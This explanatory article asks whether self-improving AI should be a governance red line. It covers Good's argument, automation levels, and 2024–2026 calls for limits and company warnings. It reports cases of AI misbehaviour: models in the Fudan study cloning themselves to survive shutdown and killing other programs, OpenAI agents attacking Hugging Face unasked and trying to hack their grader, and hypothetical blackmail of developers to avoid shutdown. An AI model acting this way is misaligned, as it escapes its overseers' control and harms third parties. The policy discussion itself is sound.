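# Should AI that can improve itself be a red line for governance?

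## What are self-improving AI, a capability threshold and a red line?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which is then better at building the next one. It was a thought experiment for decades, but several frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) now say they aim to achieve it. Many scientists, campaigners and officials want governments to step in before they succeed. Their proposals range from a complete ban to reporting requirements, and people often use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different kinds of AI system.

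### Good's argument

The idea owes its classic form to a British mathematician, I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
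4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out a link between the last two steps that Good left implicit. Suppose people built the first such machine. Because it is better at design than people are, it can build something better than anything people can build, including itself. The same reasoning then applies to the machine it builds.

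Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after building such a machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often omit this condition, which Scribner (2026) quotes in *What "RSI" means*. Good opens his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he expected one by 2000.

Chalmers names two assumptions behind the argument that one can reject. The first is that people can measure intelligence and compare it across systems, and the second is that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities. Chalmers calls the possible obstacles "defeaters", which include disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. A red line that held would be a defeater, so someone can accept Good's argument and still think that governance might interrupt the process it describes.

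An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first improvement. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he did not show that it would.

### Where the term came from

Self-improvement was among the topics for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field of AI its name, as Hall (2007) recounts in *Self-improving AI*. Attempts to build a system that could keep improving indefinitely failed for the next half century, and sceptics called the hope of building one the "bootstrap fallacy".

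The phrase "recursive self-improvement" goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who is now one of the best-known people warning about it. In *Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote about "seed AIs" and "self-enhancing intelligences". In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) credits him with the term but dates it to 2007, when the 2002 essay came out in a book.

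The meaning has since broadened. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, one of its two authors, elsewhere calls this the "maximalist" version and also describes a "prosaic" one, in which AI makes AI laboratories more productive and the speed-up compounds. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun uses the term more loosely still. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he says that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

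Thickstun is right about the practice, but we can conclude little from it about an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three claims that the loose usage conflates: that AI assists research, that better AI strengthens this assistance, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. A programmer finishing early with an AI's help is evidence only for the first claim.

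### How a frontier model is made, and what AI can take over

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the model performs well. Developers start with ideas, such as a change to the model's structure or a new source of data. They turn these ideas into code, test them on small models because mistakes at full size are expensive, and keep what works. In the main training run, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection. In further training, it practises tasks and receives a score, or reward, for doing them well. Testers then check what the finished model can do and how it behaves, and senior staff decide whether to use it inside the company (internal deployment) or release it to the public.

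AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, now take part in nearly all of this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that agents at frontier developers already write most of the research code, generate and filter training data, and supply the reward in later training. They also build the material for testing new models and summarise the results.

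Choosing what to work on has proved harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic divides model-building into engineering and research, and in June 2026 it saw the largest remaining gap in the judgement that both require, such as knowing which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. In one of its experiments, a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute (processing power). They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also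 did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Progress on single steps is also weaker evidence of overall progress than it may seem. When agents write code faster than people can check it, checking limits the pace of development, and Anthropic reports that this has happened with its own code review. AI autonomy can also vary within a single project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates how far AI could act alone at each stage of the model's development. The ratings range from partial automation to high autonomy, with more room for autonomy in operational tasks than in design. The paper concludes that autonomy is better described task by task than with one grade for the whole workflow.

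### Four degrees of automation

Automated AI research can mean anything from a coding tool to a laboratory without people. Most of the debate is about four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who does the work | Who approves the major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as assistant | People | People, with AI help on single steps | People |
| AI under direction | People | Mostly AI | People |
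| AI-run cycle with human sign-off | AI | AI | People |
| AI-run cycle without people | AI | AI | AI |

Published scales divide the same range into more levels. Pistillo and colleagues use six, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close human direction. At "AI leads", they complete most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The table's row for AI under direction includes both levels, so it covers a wide range of autonomy. The *ZGCM-1* team considers AI fully autonomous when it also identifies the research objectives.

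Human sign-off is the least stable feature in the table, because a manager can approve work they cannot follow. Pistillo and colleagues describe reviewers who face more output than they can read and must either approve it without a full review or pass the review to more AI. They suggest testing the approvers by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the humans overrule. If a company failed such a test, AI would in effect be running the cycle without people, even though humans still signed off.

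Pistillo and colleagues regard the handover as complete only when agents have both the ability to run the whole cycle and permission to do so. A developer might have a model that could run the cycle but still keep people in charge of it. Under pressure from competitors, a developer might also give authority to agents that are not yet good at the job.

### A successor, not a system rewriting itself

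The term "self-improving AI" suggests a program that edits its own code while running, which is how people pictured it early on. Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* described a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code.

Today's models cannot easily improve themselves by direct editing, because most of what a model can do resides in its weights, and no one, including the model, can read billions of numbers and correct them by hand as a programmer corrects a line of code. The practical way to get a much better model is to train another one, so the loop mostly runs through the developer. Agents based on the current model improve the code, data and experiments, the company uses these to train a new model, and the next agents are based on that model. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" in "self-improvement" means only that the process refers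 back to itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) goes a little further and treats the loop as a property of the whole research system, including people and machines, rather than of one autonomous agent.

More literal cases exist on a small scale. *ReSI* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI research agent, starting each round from the last accepted version. Following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the paper also distinguishes between self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. A program can modify itself without getting better. It can also get better within a fixed method, as a chess program does when it learns from games against itself, without getting better at designing chess programs. The improvement is recursive only when each version is better at improving the versions that follow.

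The difference between a successor and a self-rewriting program matters to a regulator because it affects whether a person can intervene. Training a large successor takes a lot of compute and somebody's approval, so a person has a chance to refuse. There might be no such chance with a program that rewrote itself while running.

### Good at AI research, or good at everything?

A system at the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Good started from a stronger system, a machine better than everyone at everything, but his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. A system might therefore start the self-improvement loop while still being poor at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

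There is reason to expect such lopsided systems, because AI research takes place on computers and many of its experiments return a score that immediately shows whether an idea worked. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work its agents do best.

Cunningham collects several terms that forecasters have coined for this narrower ability. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies, whereas "artificial superintelligence" beats the best human at every cognitive task. "ASARA" (AI systems for AI R&D automation) originally meant systems that could stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Another paper from the same year used the same acronym for AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable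 systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. A rule that used "ASARA" without defining it would leave lawyers a lot of room to dispute what it covered.

An AI that is good mainly at AI research might not stay narrow for long. Yudkowsky argued that a mind with an unusual talent for self-improvement tends to improve its other abilities too. Anthropic likewise expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to other sciences. If they are right, strength in AI research comes first and generality soon after, so a rule that waited for AGI-level systems would take effect after the self-improvement loop had started.

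### Thresholds and red lines

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which agreed measures take effect, but reaching it breaks no rule. American workplace noise law works the same way. When a worker's average exposure over an eight-hour shift reaches 85 decibels, the employer must start monitoring the noise, testing hearing and offering ear protection, but the machines may keep running. The legal exposure limit is 90 decibels, so these duties begin while there is still some margin. An early warning threshold for AI is likewise set below the dangerous level of ability, so that a system reaches it first.

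A red line is a prohibition, which can be absolute or conditional. The ban on chemical weapons is absolute, so governments that have joined the treaty may not use nerve gas, however careful they promise to be. A conditional prohibition is binding until a known requirement is met. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine until a regulator accepts the evidence that it works and is safe enough. For AI, the evidence would probably be a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

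A threshold can become a red line in practice through the measures attached to it. If a developer whose AI reaches some level of ability must stop until it can prove safety, the threshold is a conditional ban, whatever it is called. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that many decision makers already consider AI self-improvement a red line, which could mean that it should never happen or only that it should not happen yet. Anthropic says that a credible pause in development has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. There is no agreement on any of these. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a think-tank project to develop such rules, starts from the observation that there is no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring, joint action or a halt.

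In late 2026, the leading companies fall in the middle of the table of arrangements. At Anthropic and OpenAI, agents carry out most of the research work and do much of the checking, while people still set the broad direction and decide on large training runs and releases. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier developers expect agents to be able to build their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

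## Who has called for limits on self-improving AI, and what did each ask for?

In 2024, a group of scientists proposed a prohibition on self-improving AI. By September 2026, heads of government had joined the calls for limits, but they did not mention self-improvement. They asked for testing, common standards and perhaps a new international institution.

### Beijing, March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines that participants agreed on at a meeting in Beijing, starting with self-replication and self-improvement. The scientists would forbid any AI able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers the creation of new systems with "similar or greater abilities", because developers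 usually get better AI by training a successor.

The words "and assistance" make the rule stricter than one that requires only approval. If AI ran a company's whole research cycle and managers only signed off on the result, the company would break the rule, because it would have given approval but no assistance. The scientists did not say how much assistance is enough, though, and an employee who starts the training run has arguably assisted.

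"Able to" is harder to interpret, because a lawyer could defend reading it as skill or as opportunity. If it means skill, the rule limits which models a company may train, and a developer breaks it as soon as its model could build a successor unaided, even if nobody ever lets it try. If it means opportunity, the rule limits only how the company must guard its models, so a highly skilled model behind good security is still allowed.

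The scientists said developers should have to show "convincingly" that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and they wanted countries to lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They did not say what should happen after a system crossed a line.

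### The Fudan study

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai soon reported that two models had crossed the Beijing line on copying. AIwire's *AI Scientists From China Warn AI Has Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2025) describes how they instructed one model from Meta and one from Alibaba, both less powerful than the leading commercial systems, to clone themselves in the event of a shutdown. In ten trials, Meta's model produced a working copy 50% of the time and Alibaba's 90%. The models often shut down other programs to get past software conflicts or missing files. The researchers could also tell a model to pass the instruction on to its copy, which set off a chain of replication.

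Whether this crossed the line again depends on the wording. The Beijing scientists required both approval and help. The researchers told the models to copy themselves, which looks like approval, but gave them no help, so the result probably counts as a crossing. It was less dramatic than the headlines suggested, because anyone can download the two models, while a leading commercial model would have to steal its own weights from a guarded server. The copies were also no better than the originals, so the study is not evidence about whether AI can improve itself.

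The Fudan team called for international cooperation on rules against uncontrolled self-replication, but no binding limit followed. The prohibitions already in the European Union's AI Act all concern how people use AI, and none limits what a system may be capable of, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out. Some researchers thought the alarm was misplaced. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, told AIwire that talk of rogue AI distracts from the people and companies who build it.

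### A deadline without a list

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, and more than 300 had signed by mid-2026, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some signatories work at companies that an agreement would bind, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

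The signatories did not choose the red lines. The organisers write in their FAQ that they endorse no specific line and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier for people who disagree about the dangers to sign the same statement. The organisers mention self-improvement only in their examples of possible red lines, one of which is a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

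The organisers credit this example to Chinese and American scientists, but it is looser than the Beijing version. The word "significantly" exempts trivial improvements, which is sensible, but someone has to decide what is significant. The example also drops the requirement for human assistance, so a company could hand the entire research cycle to AI as long as a person authorised it. It fits poorly with the organisers' own definition of a red line as something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

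In a second appeal from 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, the possible end point of self-improvement. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety. The appeal does not mention self-improvement itself, so a company could still automate its research if it stopped before the result became superintelligent.

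*Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans that the campaign group Ekō is circulating in 2026, contains the only unconditional ban among these texts. AI systems "must not be designed so that they can" replicate or autonomously improve themselves, and it provides no way to lift the rule. Oddly, the declaration is more lenient on superintelligence, for which it sets the same two conditions as FLI's appeal. The word "designed" could weaken the ban, because developers train models to be good at programming and research in general, and a company could say that it never designed its model to improve itself.

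### What researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, reports interviews with 25 researchers from frontier developers and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split on whether regulatory red lines are a good idea, though almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. The interviews show that a researcher can fear automated AI research and still doubt that a red line is the right response. However, the sample was small and chosen for the researchers' standing, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole field.

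### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear weapons experts and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the Vatican for three days (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). They adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which is mostly about nuclear weapons and international governance. In the declaration's one sentence on self-improvement, they said that no organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", and no government should allow it, "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems".

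This is narrower than the Beijing line in two ways. It covers only full automation, so it would not apply to a company that kept one real human decision in the cycle. The condition for going ahead is also fairly easy to claim, because a developer with activity logs and an off switch could say it has the means to monitor and halt its systems even if nobody understands what those systems are doing. The participants did not require proof that the process is safe or name anyone to judge whether the means are adequate.

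The participants addressed both governments and developers, and asked for shared mechanisms, such as verification, that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its practical value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules.

### The letter from company staff

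In June, Anthropic argued that AI developers, itself included, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). At the end of July, employees across the industry took a similar position in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories early on and more than 1,300 later. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

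The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They say no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

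The signatories do not ask for a ban, or for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want the option of one, with a third party to support it. Clarke calls the request vague, which seems fair, since "pace" could describe anything from a short delay to a long stop. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that companies must coordinate to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

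The letter is better evidence of what the industry will accept than of what worried employees would demand on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that two non-profits organised the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies after it appeared.

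### September 2026: a month of appeals

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety called on all frontier developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work, without waiting for the federal government. They set a demanding condition: the developers should keep cooperating until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. The lawmakers would leave the companies to set up the framework themselves.

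Three days later Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked for international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. For example, he said AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. He also asked for independent verification in place of companies' own reports.

Türk followed this with an open letter on 14 September, and accounts of it differ. FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), says in *We must pressure AI companies* that Türk urged countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. In a later statement, civil society groups describe this as a request to the companies themselves. The UN's news report, which appears as Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential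 risks’* (2026), does not mention self-improvement. It lists other requests to the countries where frontier developers are based, such as making companies report serious incidents and checking what their AI can do. If Brakel's paraphrase is right, Türk also asked for a conditional limit on self-improvement.

Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, two days before Türk's letter. He wrote that recursive self-improvement could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI and "so must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He did not call for a ban, though "if at all" leaves room for one. His proposals included outside evaluation and more coordination between companies, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI expressed agreement with them.

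On 21 September the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. They called on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

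The leaders did not say which capabilities they had in mind. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, but they did not say what the states should do there. Testing before deployment also works poorly for self-improvement if "deployment" means public release, because by then a developer may already have spent months using the model internally to build the next one.

Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect responded with their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which welcomes the leaders' call and urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". CeSIA and The Future Society had declined to endorse any particular red line a year earlier, but now they chose one. They argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improvement would widen the gap.

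Their proposal would build on limits companies have already set themselves. Governments would turn these into one common threshold, with independent checks. An authority with legal powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, "including for internal deployment", which closes the gap in the leaders' call. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed, including FLI. The signatories do not define "safely", and "limit" could mean a ban, a cap on speed or a restriction on certain uses, so whoever ran the authority would have to settle much of the argument.

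### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials have named self-improving AI as a problem more directly than the Western heads of government have, but have not proposed a specific limit on it. TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published the third version of its AI safety framework in September 2026. The framework describes AI as already showing a self-accelerating trend that includes "recursive self-improvement". It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the trend's speed and direction might exceed human control, as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

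President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must keep refining measures to prevent loss of control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", a requirement similar to the condition in the Rome Declaration.

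The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, and it collected these quotations to show that China is willing to negotiate. They show that Chinese officials can discuss the subject in public, but they are weaker evidence that China would accept inspections or stop its own developers. The strongest Chinese support for an actual red line comes from scientists with official connections. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who signed the Global Call, belong to the leadership of China's AI safety institute.

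### November 2026: agreement in Paris and an attack on Anthropic

On 9 November six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The commitment on evaluation mentions loss of control and growing autonomy, but not self-improvement. AI Safety Connect, which also signed, had six weeks earlier asked governments to limit self-improvement.

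Nine days later, public figures including the psychologist Steven Pinker and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin signed a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The signatories want to curb the company's political influence. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, more concretely demanded that Anthropic stop its drive for self-improvement at once and push for a law that also binds its competitors. Another signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, which had just signed the Paris declaration alongside Anthropic.

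### The texts compared

| Text | Addressed to | What it forbids or requires | Kind of limit | What would lift it | Is self-improvement named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Governments and developers | No AI able to copy or improve itself without people | Conditional ban | Human approval and assistance | Yes |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Governments | Agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Bans, still to be chosen | Not stated | Only as an example |
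| *Say No To Reckless AI* | Governments and technology companies | No AI designed so that it can improve itself autonomously | Absolute ban | Nothing | Yes |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | All organisations and governments | No fully automated self-improvement without controls | Conditional ban | Means to monitor and halt it | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government | Support for tools to pace automated AI development | No ban | Does not apply | As "automating AI research" |
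| Türk's letter, September 2026, as Brakel reports it | Governments, which would press companies | Immediate limits on the use of self-improvement | Conditional limit | Research that makes it safe | Yes |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Companies, governments and UN members | Testing, common standards, perhaps an institution | No ban | Does not apply | No, only "capability thresholds" |
| *Statement on RSI 2026*, September 2026 | Governments | A limit on self-improvement and a common, verified threshold | Conditional limit | Being able to do it safely | Yes |
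| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Its own signatories | Common evaluation and compliance with safety standards | No ban | Does not apply | The evaluation commitment names loss of control |

Most of the limits in the table are conditional, so their supporters could accept self-improving AI some day, but they disagree about what would have to come first. Human approval and some human help would satisfy the Beijing scientists, and an off switch might satisfy the Rome participants. Türk and the civil society groups want evidence of safety that nobody yet knows how to produce.

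### Missing signatures and the end-of-2026 deadline

The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, are not on the published lists of governments for the leaders' call or the Paris declaration. Neither are Britain, India and Japan. France was not on the first list for the leaders' call but signed the Paris declaration. The leaders' call stayed open, and more than 27 heads of state and government had joined by 24 September. Google, Meta and xAI are not among the companies on the Paris list, although many Google and Meta employees had signed the staff letter.

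The Global Call's deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. The Next Web found none in September, and the Paris signatories agreed on evaluation and accountability instead of red lines. Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, far too little time to negotiate a treaty that has no text yet.

The organisers had also described a more modest goal for the end of the year, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement from a group of willing governments opening them. The leaders' call came closest to this goal, since it brought a coalition together and raised the idea of an international institution. But its signatories asked states only to "explore" creating one, and three days later the civil society groups were still urging them to begin negotiating thresholds.

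## Why single out the ability to build better AI?

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is obviously dangerous. AI research doesn't harm anyone in itself, and most of it looks like ordinary programming, so people who want a special limit on a model's ability to do it have to explain why that ability is dangerous. Some of the most detailed warnings come from the companies trying hardest to automate AI research. The six main reasons for a limit rest on different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

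### Anthropic's argument and its three scenarios

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) argues mainly from trends. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. The length of task that AI can handle used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

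Anthropic tried to measure research judgement as well. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. Claude's judgement is improving quickly, but these results do not show that it matches a good researcher's.

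Anthropic describes three possible futures:

1. **The trend stalls.** Good judgement might not come from more data and compute, or chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off.
2. **Gains compound, but people stay in charge.** AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. A company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. The slowest stage still limits the whole process, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading here.
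3. **AI builds its own successors.** The supply of compute sets the pace, and people mostly check the results. Anthropic is least certain what would happen to safety in this case.

A ban on fully automated self-improvement would apply only to the last of these. It would do nothing about the harms Anthropic expects if people stay in charge, such as mass surveillance and manipulation tailored to each person.

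Anthropic concludes that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It expects it would do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It sees less value in stopping alone, which would mainly change who leads.

### The September warnings

OpenAI's chief scientist went further three months later. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results give him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He believes no developer has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until shared safety requirements exist, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

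Pachocki does not propose that OpenAI stop automating research. He writes that the company focuses on self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to protect computer systems against other AI. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed on 12 September. In January he had thought it basically impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that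 hosts AI models, without being asked to, and also tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but it isn't evidence about self-improvement because the agents did not build a better AI. Amodei connects the two through speed, arguing that if AI gets more capable faster than it gets safer, the next swarm could do far more harm.

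Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, and he wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now, whereas in 2023 models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment by studying them.

### Why critics distrust the companies

Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few days before publishing the June essay. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion and recalled an old accusation of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by calling it dangerous. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the essay was "a genuine call to slow down". In his view, the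 growing share of code that AI writes shows that the technology is helpful, but not that it has made "a great leap". Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

OpenAI has similar interests. On the same weekend as Pachocki's warning, it published an account of how AI speeds up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An investor could read both the warning and the account as good news about OpenAI's progress.

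Others suspect the companies want rules that hurt their competitors. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

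Some critics share the fear and complain that the companies do too little about it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors, as Anthropic's shares had begun trading earlier that month. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a system that nobody can stop, the waits will add up to 84 days. He thinks the company should stop unconditionally.

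These interests are a good reason not to take the companies' word for how close they are, but they do not fully explain the warnings. A company that persuades governments its product is dangerous may also persuade them to restrict it, and some of the people giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Whether the arguments for a red line are sound also does not depend on who makes them.

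### It could open the way to other dangers

The worst things AI might do, such as designing a new disease, may require better AI than exists today. If so, whoever runs an AI that can find ways to make AI better at almost anything could use it to develop those dangerous abilities. This is close to Good's argument about machines that design better machines, applied to danger instead of intelligence. It suggests that a regulator who tests only for particular dangers will find each one after the process that produces it has started.

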